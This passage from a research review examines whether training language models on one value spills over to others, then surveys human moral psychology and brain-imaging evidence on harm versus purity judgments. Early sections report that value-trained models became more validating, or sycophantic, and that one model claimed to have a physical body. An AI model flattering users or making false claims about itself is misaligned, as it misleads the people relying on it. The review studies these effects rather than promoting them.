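The largest dataset has over a hundred times as many pairs as the smallest, so differences between values may partly reflect the amount of data. The labels are also noisy. Averaged over the fifteen values, annotators found the target value in 77% of the responses, and they disagreed on whether any value was present in 46% of the examples. Arora and colleagues think the figure for empathy is low because people have come to expect empathy from chatbots and mark it only when a response goes further than usual. Annotators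 checked only the preferred responses, so it's unknown whether the value was missing from the others.

Training contributed little to the post-trained models, which is a more serious limit on what the results show about transfer. The instruction-tuned Mistral model expressed the target value in 2.8% of its answers before any intervention, 4.5% after training alone, 42.9% with the system prompt alone, and 48.8% with both. The results on other values, refusals and human-like language all come from models with both training and the system prompt. For the post-trained models, these results are therefore mostly evidence about the effects of prompting a model to express a value. The base models are more informative, because training raised their rate from under 2% to between 5% and 11%, while prompting alone had no effect.

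Many of the other values affected were near-synonyms of the trained one. Models trained on creativity expressed innovation, those trained on justice expressed fairness, and those trained on honesty expressed transparency. Training on honesty also increased expressions of respect, a less obvious connection. When post-trained models were trained further on deception or violence, they still mostly expressed values such as transparency and respect, apparently because their earlier safety training had a stronger effect than the new data.

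The rise in refusals after honesty and empathy training may not show positive transfer to harmlessness, because the test, AdvBench, contains only harmful requests, and a model that refused everything would get a perfect score. Some of the datasets may also have taught refusal directly, since responses that bring up the law often decline to help, and two of the four sources were built partly from harmful requests. Arora and colleagues point out, though, that the pairs for positive values don't come only from safety data. Training on creativity lowered refusals even more than training on violence or deception did, which is less surprising given that training barely instilled those two values.

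Training on each of the fifteen values also made the models more human-like in some ways. On AnthroBench, a test of fourteen behaviours such as claiming to have emotions or a childhood, every value increased empathy towards the user and validation of the user's feelings and opinions. The instruction-tuned Mistral model trained on the humour data also claimed to have a physical body. Expressions of desire fell, which the researchers attribute to the high rate in the original models.

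Arora and colleagues conclude that learning any of these values makes models more sycophantic. Validation is related to sycophancy, but telling a grieving user that their feelings make sense is different from agreeing with a false claim, which AnthroBench doesn't test. On TruthfulQA, honesty training improved the instruction-tuned models.

Legality, humour and violence are unlikely to each have their own connection to empathy. A change that appears whichever trait is targeted looks more like drift, or a general effect of adding a system prompt about values. The researchers compared each model with the original, not with a version trained and prompted on something neutral, so their results can't separate these explanations.

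### Schwartz's circle of values

A theory of how values are related would help distinguish spillover from drift, because it would predict the direction of each effect. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic values arranged in a circle, with compatible values next to each other and conflicting ones on opposite sides. Power, which he defines as status and control over people and resources, is next to achievement. Both are opposite universalism, which is concern for the welfare of all people and nature.

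Han, Choi and colleagues (2025) tested the theory on GPT-4o in *Value Portrait*. They first had 681 people fill in Schwartz's questionnaire and rate, on a six-point scale, how closely various responses to everyday questions matched their own thoughts. They counted a response as a measure of power if people who valued power rated it higher. They then told GPT-4o in a system prompt that it valued power, gave it a definition of power, and had it rate the same responses.

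Its score rose by 0.55 for power and 0.49 for achievement, and fell by 1.10 for universalism and 0.86 for benevolence (care for the people one is close to). These changes fit the theory, as do the results for several other pairs of values. Steering towards hedonism lowered tradition and conformity, and steering towards conformity raised security.

The rest of the results fit less well. Steering towards benevolence raised benevolence by only 0.11 but security by 1.08. Steering towards security raised self-direction most, by 0.84, although Schwartz places the two on opposing sides. Only four of the ten values rose more than all the others when targeted. On average, the target moved by 0.47 and the other values moved by 0.31, up or down, or about two-thirds as much. That is far more than the quarter in Hunter and colleagues' experiments, though the scales differ.

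The benchmark's design probably increases both the spillover and the agreement with Schwartz. One response can count as a measure of several values if the same people rated it highly, so a model that gives a high rating to a response associated with both power and achievement will score higher on both. Han and colleagues also subtract the model's average rating from each score, so a rise in one value's score tends to lower the others.

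Since GPT-4o was only prompted, the experiment mainly shows how it portrays someone who values power. Its portrayals of groups of people can be quite inaccurate. Its hedonism scores differed by 0.74 depending on whether it was told that it was politically left-wing or right-wing, while real people on the left and right differed by 0.03 in a European survey.

### Training a model to keep its other values

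In *Survey-to-Behavior*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) changed models' ratings of Schwartz's ten values by training instead of prompting. They wrote 594 short statements that each express one of the values, such as a belief in honest communication. They then fine-tuned three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters to rate the statements for one value as 1 out of 6. On statements the models hadn't seen, ratings for that value fell by 2.26 to 2.57 points, depending on the model, while ratings for the other values changed by only 0.18 to 0.56 points.

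The untargeted values thus moved between 7% and 23% as far as the target. But the training data also included statements about the other nine values, with the model's usual ratings as the correct answers. This explicitly trained the model to keep those ratings unchanged, so the result isn't evidence that the values are independent. It does suggest that developers can limit spillover by including the other values in the training data, as Anthropic did when it mixed helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons.

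Nie and colleagues then checked whether the new ratings affected moral judgments. They used posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong, and measured how far each model's verdict shifted in the direction expected of someone who cares less about the target value. The average shift was 18.5 percentage points for Qwen3, 10.6 for Llama 3.1 and 5.1 for Falcon3. They tested each value on posts where that value was at stake, so the results don't show whether judgments about other values also changed.

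Conformity was the clearest failure. Its ratings fell as intended, but verdicts moved slightly in the wrong direction in all three models. Many of its training statements were about following rules or showing restraint, while those for other values more often described taking action. The researchers then reworded statements for two of the values in ways meant to keep the values the same. After they rewrote the conformity statements to describe actions, the verdicts moved the right way. Rewriting the universalism statements as constraints had the opposite effect, and in Qwen3 the shift went from 14.6 points in the expected direction to 11.8 points in the wrong direction.

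Nie and colleagues also tested two of the values in text-based adventure games that reward players for reaching goals and record any harm done along the way. Models trained to care less about achievement scored fewer points and committed fewer moral violations, though the fall was very small for Llama 3.1. Caring less about power had no consistent effect. Violations fell in two models but rose in Llama 3.1. They attribute this to "power" meaning different things in the two tests. The survey statements describe legitimate influence and a good reputation, while the games count attempts to gain power and the harm those attempts cause.

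## Human moral judgment: behavioural evidence for one system or several

Psychologists have disagreed for about two decades about whether someone who condemns both theft and incest reaches the two verdicts by the same mental process or by different ones. If one process produces both verdicts, learning to judge one kind of wrong should make it easier to judge the other.

DeScioli, Asao and Kurzban (2012), in *Omissions and Byproducts across Moral Domains*, set out where the two sides differ. Both accept that people recognise theft and incest by different means, since recognising theft depends on knowing who owns what and recognising incest depends on knowing who is related to whom. They disagree about whether a single process then works out how wrong any recognised act is, or whether each kind of wrong has its own process for doing this.

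Most experiments measure only the final rating of wrongness. A difference or similarity in how people judge theft and incest could therefore come from how they recognise the acts or from how they work out wrongness. Nearly all the evidence has this problem, whether it favours one system or several.

### Moral foundations and dyadic morality

Jonathan Haidt, Jesse Graham and their colleagues defend the several-process view in Moral Foundations Theory. They propose that people evolved separate sets of intuitions about care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity, each in response to a different recurring problem of social life. The sight of suffering triggers the care intuitions, for example, while bodily fluids, taboo foods and some sexual practices trigger those about purity. (Researchers often call the care domain "harm".)

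The best argument for several systems is that people go on condemning some acts after hearing that nobody was hurt. Many people who read about harmless, consensual incest insist that it is wrong but can't explain why, which Haidt calls moral dumbfounding. Liberals also tend to give harm more weight than purity, while conservatives weigh the two about equally. This difference is easier to explain if harm and purity are separate concerns.

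Kurt Gray and Chelsea Schein defend the single-process view in their theory of dyadic morality. They propose that people compare every act with one template, in which someone intentionally damages a vulnerable victim, and condemn the act more the better it fits. Condemnation depends on the harm people perceive, and the victim can be a soul, a society or the person who performs the act.

Gray and Schein's best argument is that people see victims even where researchers have tried to remove them. In experiments they published with Adrian Ward in 2014, people reported victims of supposedly harmless wrongs even when they had to answer quickly, which left little time to invent a justification. In their view, liberals and conservatives use the same process but disagree about what is harmful. Defining harm this broadly makes the theory hard to refute, because a defender can nearly always suggest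 a victim that someone might have had in mind.

### Accidental poisoning and accidental incest

The best-known evidence for separate processes comes from *When ignorance is no excuse* (Young and Saxe, 2011). In the first experiment, 241 people each read one story and rated the act from 1 (not at all wrong) to 7 (very wrong). The stories were about harming someone with poison or an allergen, having sex with a close relative, and eating a pet dog or drinking urine. The person knew what they were doing in only half of the stories.

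Ignorance lowered the rating for harm from 6.68 to 2.05, but lowered the rating for incest only from 6.03 to 4.24 and for taboo food and drink only from 6.29 to 5.28. Psychologists call this difference the intent-by-domain effect. They often measure it by partial η², the share of the variation in ratings that the effect accounts for once the experiment's other effects are set aside. Partial η² was 0.15 for harm against incest and 0.23 for harm against taboo food. It was 0.07 in a second experiment, which had 80 people and used stories about a stranger instead of "you".

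Young and Saxe also tested simpler explanations. Other participants found accidental incest no more upsetting than accidental poisoning, and thought the person had no more control or knowledge than in the poisoning case. The accident result was reversed for failed attempts, as people judged a failed attempt to harm someone more harshly than a failed attempt at incest.

The effect has been reproduced with the same stories. Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Replicating different roles of intent across moral domains*, recruited 400 people for a preregistered replication of the second experiment and found a partial η² of 0.11. But they used only one harm story and one incest story, so the result is weak evidence about harm and purity in general.

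### Are purity stories just weirder?

Gray and Keeney argued in 2015 that the purity stories in this research were stranger and less serious than the harm stories. If they are right, researchers may have been measuring how people respond to strangeness. Someone absorbed by the thought of siblings having sex might pay too little attention to whether the siblings knew they were related.

Sweetman and Newman (2020), in *Attentional efficiency does not explain the mental state × domain effect*, tested this with 544 people. Each person judged both versions of the poisoning and incest stories and did a ten-minute attention task that measures how quickly people can tell which way an arrow points. The task scores alertness, the ability to direct attention, and the ability to ignore distractions. If poor attention caused the effect, people with better attention should have shown less of it, but the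 effect was about the same size regardless of people's scores on all three measures.

This counts against one version of the weirdness explanation, though not a strong version. A bizarre story might distract everyone equally, including people who are good at the arrow task. Weirdness could also affect judgment without affecting attention, for instance by making the person seem to have a bad character.

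Matching the stories is a better test. Kupfer, Inbar and Tybur (2020), in *Reexamining the role of intent in moral judgements of purity violations*, first point out a flaw in one of the original stories, in which your partner freezes the meat of your dead dog and you later eat it. In the accidental version you think the meat is beef, but your partner still froze the dog, so readers may be condemning what your partner did.

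Kupfer and colleagues wrote 14 pairs of everyday stories, keeping the two stories in each pair as similar as possible. In one pair, a man bakes a birthday cake with flour that contains weevils in the purity version and bits of glass in the harm version, and he either sees them or doesn't. Among 237 people, the effect of intent no longer differed to a statistically significant degree between harm and purity (p = 0.079).

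The table shows how many points an innocent intention lowered the wrongness rating in each experiment, on a seven-point scale. One of the experiments, from *Harming Ourselves and Defiling Others* (Chakroff, Dungan and Young, 2013), varied whether the victim was oneself or someone else.

| Experiment | Harm | Purity | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Young and Saxe, taboo food and drink | 4.63 | 1.01 | 3.62 |
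| Young and Saxe, incest | 4.63 | 1.79 | 2.84 |
| Sweetman and Newman, attention study | 4.14 | 2.58 | 1.56 |
| Chakroff and colleagues | 2.1 | 0.8 | 1.3 |
| Kupfer and colleagues, matched stories | 2.85 | 2.33 | 0.52 |

The difference with matched stories is less than a fifth of the difference with the original stories. Some of the drop could come from other changes in design. Kupfer and colleagues also left out sexual acts, so their results don't show whether the incest effect would shrink as much.

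Their second experiment is harder to reconcile with the weirdness explanation. They gave 401 people stories about disgusting acts. Half the acts were ordinary, and the other half were as strange as those in earlier research, such as drinking urine. An innocent intention lowered ratings by 2.94 points for the ordinary acts and 2.66 for the strange ones, and the difference was not significant. If strangeness stopped people from considering intent, the reduction for strange acts should have been much smaller. Flaws in particular stories, like the one about the dog, are a likelier cause of the large early effects.

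The nonsignificant difference in the 2020 experiment may still be real. In *Stimulus-category confounds reduce, but do not explain, different roles of intent*, Sweetman and McManus (2026) calculated that with only 14 stories, the experiment had at most a 25% chance of detecting a small effect, however many people took part. They added 56 stories, ran the experiment again with 226 people, and found a small but significant effect. The 2020 result also became significant when they reanalysed it with a model that doesn't assume equal spacing between the points on the rating scale.

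In their review *Mental states*, Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues (2026) conclude that intent matters equally for harmful and disgusting acts. They cite a forthcoming study that found the same in Iran, where purity is an important moral concern. "Almost equally" would fit the evidence better. As Sweetman and McManus acknowledge, a small difference could come from separate processes or from a single process that gives intent a little less weight when the act is disgusting.

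### Anger, disgust and the victim

Harm and purity violations also tend to provoke different emotions. In *Moral anger, but not moral disgust, responds to intentionality*, Russell and Giner-Sorolla (2011) varied whether an act was intentional, whether it did harm, and whether it broke a norm about the body by involving human flesh. They concluded that anger depends on harm and intent, while disgust depends only on the broken norm.

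Kupfer and colleagues object that people may find the thought of eating human flesh revolting regardless of who is to blame, so their disgust need not reflect a moral judgment. Kupfer, Fessler and colleagues compare this with seeing a stabbing, which is horrifying even if it was an accident, although how we judge the person holding the knife depends heavily on intent. In the matched stories, people did find intentional acts grosser than accidental ones (3.44 against 2.26 on a scale from 0 to 6). Russell and Giner-Sorolla would probably attribute this difference to anger, because they found that anger explains why disgust appears to respond to intent.

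Researchers also disagree about which moral judgments involve disgust. Some link it to every kind of moral judgment, others only to violations of bodily or spiritual purity, and others only to acts that suggest a risk of infection. *Harm Mediates the Disgust-Immorality Link* argues that disgusting acts seem immoral because they seem harmful. If so, dyadic morality could explain these judgments without a separate purity process.

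The victim seems to matter as much as the type of act. In the first experiment by Chakroff and colleagues, 331 people read about harmful or impure acts done either to oneself or to another person. An innocent intention lowered scores by 2.0 points for acts done to others but by only 0.9 for acts done to oneself (partial η² of 0.03), an effect similar in size to the difference between harmful and impure acts in the table (0.04). After a statistical correction for the overlap between ratings of harm and impurity, people saw harmful acts against oneself as more impure than harmful.

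The political difference depended on the victim too. Conservatives were harsher than liberals mainly on acts done to oneself, and showed no sign of being especially harsh on impure acts. Typical purity stories involve people's own bodies, while typical harm stories involve another victim, so earlier research could easily have confused the effect of who the victim is with the effect of impurity. Chakroff and colleagues doubt that moral domains are discrete categories, and suggest that comparing extreme examples such as murder and incest has made them look more separate than they are.

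Other results do suggest that purity is distinctive. Dungan, Chakroff and Young (2017), in *The relevance of moral norms in distinct relational contexts*, found that perceived harm predicts condemnation equally well whoever the victim is, but perceived impurity predicts it better for acts done to oneself. Rottman and Young (2019) varied the amount of each violation, using words such as "occasionally" and "regularly" for both harmful and impure acts. The amount affected judgments of impure acts much less than judgments of harmful ones. This is surprising because psychologists had generally assumed that outcomes matter more where intentions matter less, which would make people more sensitive to the amount of impurity than to the amount of harm.

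### Omissions and by-products

DeScioli and colleagues looked for similarities instead. People usually judge it less wrong to let something bad happen than to do it, but most of the evidence was about killing and injury. The researchers wrote paired stories for twelve offences, including theft, cannibalism, flag-burning and prostitution. In one pair, a man pays for sex at a massage parlour, while another man leaves a tip and doesn't object when the masseuse begins oral sex.

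The 151 students who read these stories judged the omission significantly less wrong for eleven of the twelve offences. For the twelfth, marijuana, the difference was in the same direction but not quite significant. When students judged the active version first, though, the effect disappeared for four offences.

Two further experiments compared violations that serve as a means to a goal with violations that are a foreseen by-product. In one pair of scenarios, Tina takes heroin pills to treat her backache, while Tracy wants aspirin for hers, but the aspirin is mixed up with heroin pills and she swallows them all. A sample of 95 students rated the by-product version significantly less wrong for six of the twelve offences, and a larger online sample did so for eight. When the online participants had to say which version was worse, a majority chose the means version for every offence, from 58%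 for group sex to 92% for pollution.

DeScioli and colleagues think it unlikely that separate processes would all have evolved the same pattern, and conclude that a single process judges many kinds of wrong. But the four offences that showed no by-product effect on the rating scale in either experiment were all standard purity violations: buying sex, selling sex, group sex and cannibalism. In the online sample, the effect was also significantly smaller for sexual offences (2.64 points out of 100, compared with 4.77 for the others). The researchers point out that the experiments weren't designed to compare the size of the effect across offences, since the stories differ in many other ways. Still, the pattern resembles the one for intent, which counts in both domains but seems to count for less in purity.

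The shared pattern may also come from a step before moral judgment. Understanding that Tracy didn't want the heroin requires reasoning about goals and causes, which people also use outside morality. Separate processes for judging wrongness could all use the results of that reasoning, and each would then show a by-product effect.

### Perceived harm

Dyadic morality predicts that people will see harm in the purity violations they condemn, and they usually do. In *Differentiating Social and Moral Norms in Perceived Internalization*, Deutchman and Yang (2026) asked 535 people about norms of harm, fairness, generosity, purity and convention. Participants rated the acts forbidden by purity norms about as harmful as the acts chosen to represent harm. Perceived harm also partly explained why they felt more internal motivation to follow norms against harm than several other kinds of norms. In the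 70 matched stories used by Sweetman and McManus, ratings of harm and impurity correlated at 0.78.

When Americans judged people who broke social-distancing rules during the COVID-19 pandemic, perceived harm was the stronger predictor of condemnation, but perceived impurity still predicted condemnation after accounting for harm.

Defenders of separate foundations reply that people may see harm in an act because they already condemn it. There is evidence that moral judgment affects how much harm people perceive. A halo effect could also raise the correlation between ratings of harm and wrongness, as it did for the AI essay judges. Having one group rate harm and another rate wrongness would remove that effect, but it wouldn't show which judgment comes first.

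A direct test would change how harmful an act seems and check whether condemnation changes with it. Researchers have tried this by giving readers stories about incest between siblings and telling them that no harm was done. Many readers still condemn the act. The test works only if they believe what they are told, and a reader may reasonably suspect that the siblings will regret it later.

### What questionnaires can show

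Haidt, Graham and their colleagues also have a 30-item questionnaire. On half the items, people rate how relevant a consideration is to right and wrong, such as whether someone suffered, and on the other half they rate how much they agree with moral statements. Researchers then use factor analysis to look for groups of items on which the same people tend to score high or low.

In 2011 Graham and colleagues reported that five factors fitted answers to their moral questionnaire better than fewer did. But people who care strongly about loyalty also tend to care about authority and purity, and those who value care tend to value fairness, so two broad factors capture much of the pattern. In 2020 Iurino and Saucier tested the five-factor structure in 27 countries and found little support for it. In 2023 Mohammad Atari, Haidt, Graham and colleagues published a revised questionnaire, based on data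 from 25 populations, which splits fairness into equality and proportionality (people getting what they deserve), making six foundations. Deutchman and Yang describe the evidence for five foundations as mixed, but think it supports some distinctions, such as those between harm, fairness and loyalty.

Even if researchers agreed on the number of factors, they couldn't infer from it how many mental processes people use. Suppose everyone judges acts purely by harm, but religious people believe that sacrilege harms the soul and others don't. The purity items would then form their own factor, although everyone uses the same process. Conversely, if people had five separate processes, but some people were strict about everything and others were relaxed, their answers would still show a strong general factor.

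A correlation between care and fairness scores shows that people who value one tend to value the other, but not that teaching someone to value care more would make them value fairness more too. Parents, religion or temperament could affect both. OpenAI's correlations between alignment evaluations have the same weakness.

### Do moral judgments have anything in common?

The philosopher Walter Sinnott-Armstrong and the psychologist Thalia Wheatley question both sides' usual assumption that moral judgments form a natural group. They consider six features that might unite these judgments: their content, how they feel, their force, their form, their function and the brain mechanisms behind them. They conclude that none is both shared by all moral judgments and unique to them. Harm cannot be the common content if people condemn some acts they believe are harmless, and no single feeling can unite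 moral judgments if some wrongs cause anger and others disgust.

If they are right, a result about one kind of moral judgment gives little reason to expect the same of another. Similarly, remembering a friend's birthday and remembering how to swim are both memory, but a finding about one may not hold for the other.

One reply is that moral judgments have similar consequences even if their causes differ. DeScioli and colleagues list outrage, censure and prohibition among the typical results of treating something as a moral matter. These reactions may not be unique to morality, since a referee's bad decision can also cause outrage.

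The argument is also weaker against transfer than against a general theory of morality. For a judgment about cruelty to carry over to unfairness, the two must share a feature that helps predict the verdict, such as disregard for another person, but that feature doesn't have to be present in every moral judgment.

### Teaching people a rule

Learning experiments bear on transfer more directly than the evidence above, but they are scarce. The most relevant are in *Moral Empiricism and the Bias for Act-Based Rules* (Ayars and Nichols, 2017). People usually assume that a new rule forbids causing an outcome but not allowing it to happen. Ayars and Nichols taught one group of participants three rules that forbade allowing an outcome, and another group three rules that forbade only causing one. Both groups then had to work out the scope of a new rule. The first group was more likely to think that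 the new rule also forbade allowing the outcome.

In another of their experiments, participants who had seen examples of laws that punish accidents were more likely to think that a new rule covered accidents. People therefore applied what they had learned from one set of rules about whether omissions or intentions matter to a new rule.

This offers another explanation for the omission effect that DeScioli and colleagues found across many offences. Most rules that people learn forbid actions, so they may come to expect every rule to forbid actions, whether it concerns theft, sex or flags. The shared pattern could then result from transfer between domains and wouldn't require a single evolved process for judging them all.

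However, the participants were working out what an unfamiliar rule covered, not deciding whether an act was wrong. The experiments also didn't teach a rule about harm and then test it on purity or fairness. An experiment closer to the reward-model ones would teach people that accidents are no excuse for one kind of harm, then have them judge other kinds of accidental harm, as well as accidental purity violations and unfairness. It would also need a group that learned an unrelated strict rule, because learning any strict rule might make people judge everything more harshly.

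## Human moral judgment: evidence from brain imaging

A brain scan records activity while people are still judging, whereas a rating of wrongness records only their final judgment. If people use a single process to judge theft, assault and incest, all three judgments should produce some of the same brain activity. Functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI) tracks changes in blood oxygen, which follow the activity of nearby neurons by a few seconds. It measures these changes about every two seconds in blocks of brain a few millimetres wide, called voxels.

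The older way to analyse the scans is to average the activity in a region and test whether one kind of story raises it more than another. Pattern analysis compares the activity voxel by voxel. Suppose four voxels respond to assault at levels of 3, 1, 3 and 1, and to theft at 1, 3, 1 and 3. The average is 2 for both, so averaging shows no difference, but a simple classifier could tell them apart every time. Like a probe on a reward model, such a classifier shows that the activity contains the information, but not that the brain uses it to decide what is wrong.

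### Harm, dishonesty and sexual disgust

In *Is Morality Unified?* (2011), Parkinson, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues scanned 38 people as they read 14 short stories about physical harm, 14 about dishonesty, 14 about sexual disgust and 14 neutral ones. After each story, participants pressed a button for "wrong" or "not wrong". In one harm story, a woman hits a drunk friend to make him drop his car keys, and he falls and gets a concussion. In a disgust story, adult siblings have sex once, using birth control. The researchers chose moral stories that between 30% and 70% of pilot participants had called wrong, to get plenty of both verdicts.

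Parkinson and colleagues compared brain activity for the acts each person judged wrong with activity for the neutral stories, and found three largely different networks. Harm activated areas that other studies link to understanding and imagining actions, dishonesty activated areas for thinking about other people's beliefs, and disgust activated areas involved in emotion. Only one cluster of 28 voxels, about three-quarters of a cubic centimetre near the front of the brain, responded to all three. It also responded to harmful and dishonest acts that people judged not wrong, so it probably isn't where the brain decides whether an act is wrong. The researchers suggest that it helps people make sense of others in ambiguous situations, since the moral stories were ambiguous by design and the neutral ones weren't.

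Comparing "wrong" with "not wrong" verdicts on the same kind of act is a better test of how the brain judges wrongness. Parkinson and colleagues found no significant differences between these verdicts within any of the three categories, but they say they lacked the statistical power to find them. The three networks may therefore have little to do with the verdicts. They may instead reflect imagining the act, since people who read about a fight imagine it even if they decide it was justified.

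The disgust stories also provoked more emotion than the harm and dishonesty stories, and used 15 emotion verbs, compared with four in the harm stories and five in the dishonesty stories. People judged 73% of the disgusting acts wrong, compared with 55% of the harmful ones. Parkinson and colleagues accept that the stories' content almost certainly affected how people processed them, and treat this as further evidence that moral violations are diverse. But both sides already agree that people recognise different wrongs in different ways, and the experiment doesn't show whether people then use a common process to judge how wrong they are.

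An earlier experiment avoided one of these problems. In 2008, Jana Schaich Borg, Debra Lieberman and Kent Kiehl scanned 50 people as they read about incest, nonsexual immoral acts, and contact with sources of infection. People rated incest and the other immoral acts about equally wrong, yet the two produced very different, though overlapping, brain activity. Severity is therefore unlikely to explain the difference in brain activity, though the content of the acts could.

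In the same experiment, immoral acts and sources of infection activated many of the same brain areas, which suggested a link between physical disgust and moral judgment. Oaten, Stevenson and colleagues (2018), in *Moral Violations and the Experience of Disgust and Anger*, traced this kind of overlap to physically revolting details in the moral stories rather than to the moral violations. They scanned only 22 people, but their result shows that overlap in brain activity, like differences in it, can come from the content of the stimuli.

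### The similarity of harm and purity violations

Wasserman, Chakroff and colleagues (2017), in *Illuminating the conceptual structure of the space of moral violations*, used pattern analysis to measure how similar the brain's responses were for each pair of stories. They scanned 39 people, 14 of whom had autism, and found no difference between the groups. The stories described 24 harm violations (half physical, half psychological) and 24 purity violations (half incest, half contamination, such as drinking blood).

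Harm and purity violations produced similar patterns of brain activity in a network much like the one people use to think about other minds. The patterns for harm stories were most alike in the precuneus, towards the back of the brain, whether the harm was physical or psychological. The patterns for purity stories were alike in a wider set of areas, most clearly the left inferior frontal gyrus, but these areas were largely different for incest and contamination. Purity therefore looks less like a single domain than harm does. The precuneus also appeared in several of the other comparisons, and Wasserman and colleagues say that all moral violations may tend to produce similar patterns there.

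The average ratings show how much the stories differed in other ways. Wrongness is rated from 1 to 4, and higher numbers mean more disgusting, weird or wrong.

| Type of story | Disgust | Weirdness | Wrongness, intentional | Wrongness, accidental |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 2.42 | 4.35 | 3.67 | 1.70 |
| Psychological harm | 1.85 | 4.25 | 3.17 | 1.71 |
| Incest | 3.34 | 5.78 | 3.50 | 1.93 |
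| Contamination | 3.69 | 5.20 | 2.39 | 1.47 |

A clustering algorithm put 47 of the 48 violations into the correct domain using only ratings of twelve such features. Any of these features, or several together, could have produced the differences in brain patterns. Disgust ratings slightly improved predictions of which stories had similar patterns in the left inferior frontal gyrus, even after the researchers accounted for domain.

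The wrongness ratings also complicate the idea that intent matters much less for purity than for harm. An innocent intention lowered the rating by 1.97 points for physical harm and only 0.92 for contamination, but it lowered the rating slightly more for incest (1.57) than for psychological harm (1.46). In 2016 Chakroff and colleagues analysed scans from the same project and reported that brain patterns encode intent for harmful acts but not for impure ones. People judged accidental incest much less harshly than deliberate incest, so their brains must have represented intent somewhere, and a classifier's failure to find information in a scan is weak evidence that the information isn't there.

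### Identifying the moral foundation from brain activity

A larger study, *Moral foundations elicit shared and dissociable cortical activation modulated by political ideology* (Hopp, Sinnott-Armstrong, Weber and colleagues, 2023), tested the categories of Moral Foundations Theory. It scanned 64 people who rated short descriptions of moral violations, such as cheating on a test, and of merely odd behaviour, such as drinking coffee with a spoon. On average, the moral violations produced more activity in brain areas used for thinking about other minds. Pattern analysis of the scans could also identify which foundation an act violated.

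In UC Santa Barbara's announcement, Hopp says that this classification is possible only because the foundations produce distinct brain activity. That is true, but the activity could differ because people were reading about different things. A story about an injury and one about disrespect for a flag would produce different patterns even if people judged both by the same process. The announcement compares the result with telling from activity in one visual area whether someone is looking at a house or a face. This comparison arguably also supports the view that people use the same process to judge different foundations, because the same visual area responds to both houses and faces, though with different patterns.

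The shared activity may also have other explanations. People took longer to rate the moral violations than the odd behaviour, so some of the activity may reflect longer or harder thinking of any kind.

Brain responses to the foundations also varied with political ideology. Moral Foundations Theory and dyadic morality both predict that liberals and conservatives will respond differently, so this finding doesn't show whether moral judgment relies on one system or several.

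Asking everyone for the same kind of rating could itself create shared brain activity. *Four-dimensional neural space for moral inference* (Chen, Santavirta and colleagues, 2026) avoided this problem by scanning people while they watched a film full of moral content without making explicit judgments. Other viewers rated the film from moment to moment on twenty moral dimensions, which fell into four groups. Each group had its own pattern of brain activity, but the groups also shared some areas, so a rating task can't be the only source of overlap. The separate patterns remain hard to interpret because film scenes with different moral content also look and sound different.

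### "Everywhere and maybe nowhere"

In *Where in the brain is morality?*, Young and Dungan (2012) answer "everywhere and maybe nowhere". Early researchers compared moral with nonmoral statements, hoping to find a part of the brain devoted to morality. They mostly found areas for emotion and for thinking about other minds, even when they tried to match the statements on emotional and social content.

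These areas affect moral judgment. People with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, which supports emotional responses, judge failed murder attempts more leniently than other people do, and more leniently than they judge accidental harm. When researchers used magnetic pulses to disrupt the right temporoparietal junction, an area involved in working out what others believe and intend, participants gave less weight to intentions and more to outcomes. Disrupting an area gives better evidence than scanning it, because it shows that changing the brain's activity changes the judgment.

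But people also use these areas when no moral question is involved. Young and Dungan argue that a uniquely moral area would have to handle all moral judgments, from harm to purity, and nothing else, and that nobody has found one. People may not need one. They might judge wrongness from cause, intention and harm, much as they can work out a cylinder's volume from its height and radius without a separate faculty for volume.

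If Young and Dungan are right, the overlap found by Hopp and Wasserman may show only that people think about other people's minds when they judge many kinds of acts. Some learning could still transfer. Someone who learned to pay more attention to what others intended might judge accidental poisoning, accidental theft and accidental incest more leniently. But learning that a particular kind of injury is worse than it seems wouldn't necessarily change how someone judges disloyalty.

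### Training on one moral domain and testing on another

A later preprint, *A sensitive and specific neural signature robustly predicts graded computations*, comes much closer to the cross-value test for reward models. Hopp, Youk and colleagues trained models to predict from people's brain activity how wrong they rated an act. They trained each model on a single domain and tested it on all the others. The main sample of 64 people appears to be the one from the 2023 study.

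The table gives the average correlation, within each person, between predicted and actual ratings. A useless model would score about 0, and a reversed one would score below 0. The third column averages the scores on the other moral domains. (Sanctity is another name for purity, and liberty concerns oppression.)

| Trained on | Same domain | Other moral domains | Social norms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical harm | 0.36 | 0.42 | −0.05 |
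| Emotional harm | 0.17 | 0.24 | 0.55 |
| Fairness | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.09 |
| Liberty | 0.41 | 0.32 | 0.22 |
| Loyalty | 0.18 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Authority | −0.03 | −0.04 | 0.31 |
| Sanctity | 0.43 | 0.29 | 0.12 |
| Social norms | 0.03 | −0.30 | 0.03 |

Four models, those trained on physical harm, fairness, liberty and sanctity, predicted ratings in their own moral domain to a statistically significant degree. They also significantly predicted ratings in other domains in 23 of 24 tests; the exception was the fairness model tested on loyalty. Their average correlation was 0.46 in their own domains and 0.33 in others. So a signal that tracks the wrongness of one kind of act also tracks the wrongness of others, though less closely, even though a classifier can tell the kinds of act apart.

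The model trained on physical harm predicted sanctity ratings better (0.57) than the model trained on sanctity did (0.43). Dyadic morality would predict this if people condemn impure acts because they see harm in them. But the sanctity model scored only 0.22 on physical harm, and the theory doesn't obviously explain such a large asymmetry.

The loyalty and authority models mostly failed to transfer, but they also failed on their own domains, so they may have learned nothing useful. The social-norms model couldn't predict ratings of social norms either. Its predictions were significantly reversed in six of the seven moral domains, which looks like the below-chance transfer in reward models, but it isn't clear what the model had learned that could be reversed. If people gave nearly all the norm violations the lowest rating, the model would have had little variation to learn from.

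Hopp, Youk and colleagues also trained a model on all the domains together. It scored between 0.77 and 0.90 in every moral domain, much better than the models trained on single domains. In the main sample, its average response to each story correlated significantly with the story's average wrongness rating in five of the seven moral domains. In two new samples of 30 people, one in California and one in Amsterdam, the correlation was significant only for sanctity. Each domain had too few stories to detect a modest correlation, but the transfer results clearly need testing in new people.

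A third new sample, of 27 people at Duke University, also read 30 stories from six moral domains the model wasn't trained on. The model's responses correlated significantly with the ratings for reciprocity and heroism, but not for family, property, group or deference. This is a weak test because each domain had only five stories, and the correlations ranged from −0.08 to 0.93. Hopp, Youk and colleagues (2026) have since released scans of 152 people from four studies that used the same set of moral stories (*The Moral Foundations MRI Collection*), so other researchers can try better tests.

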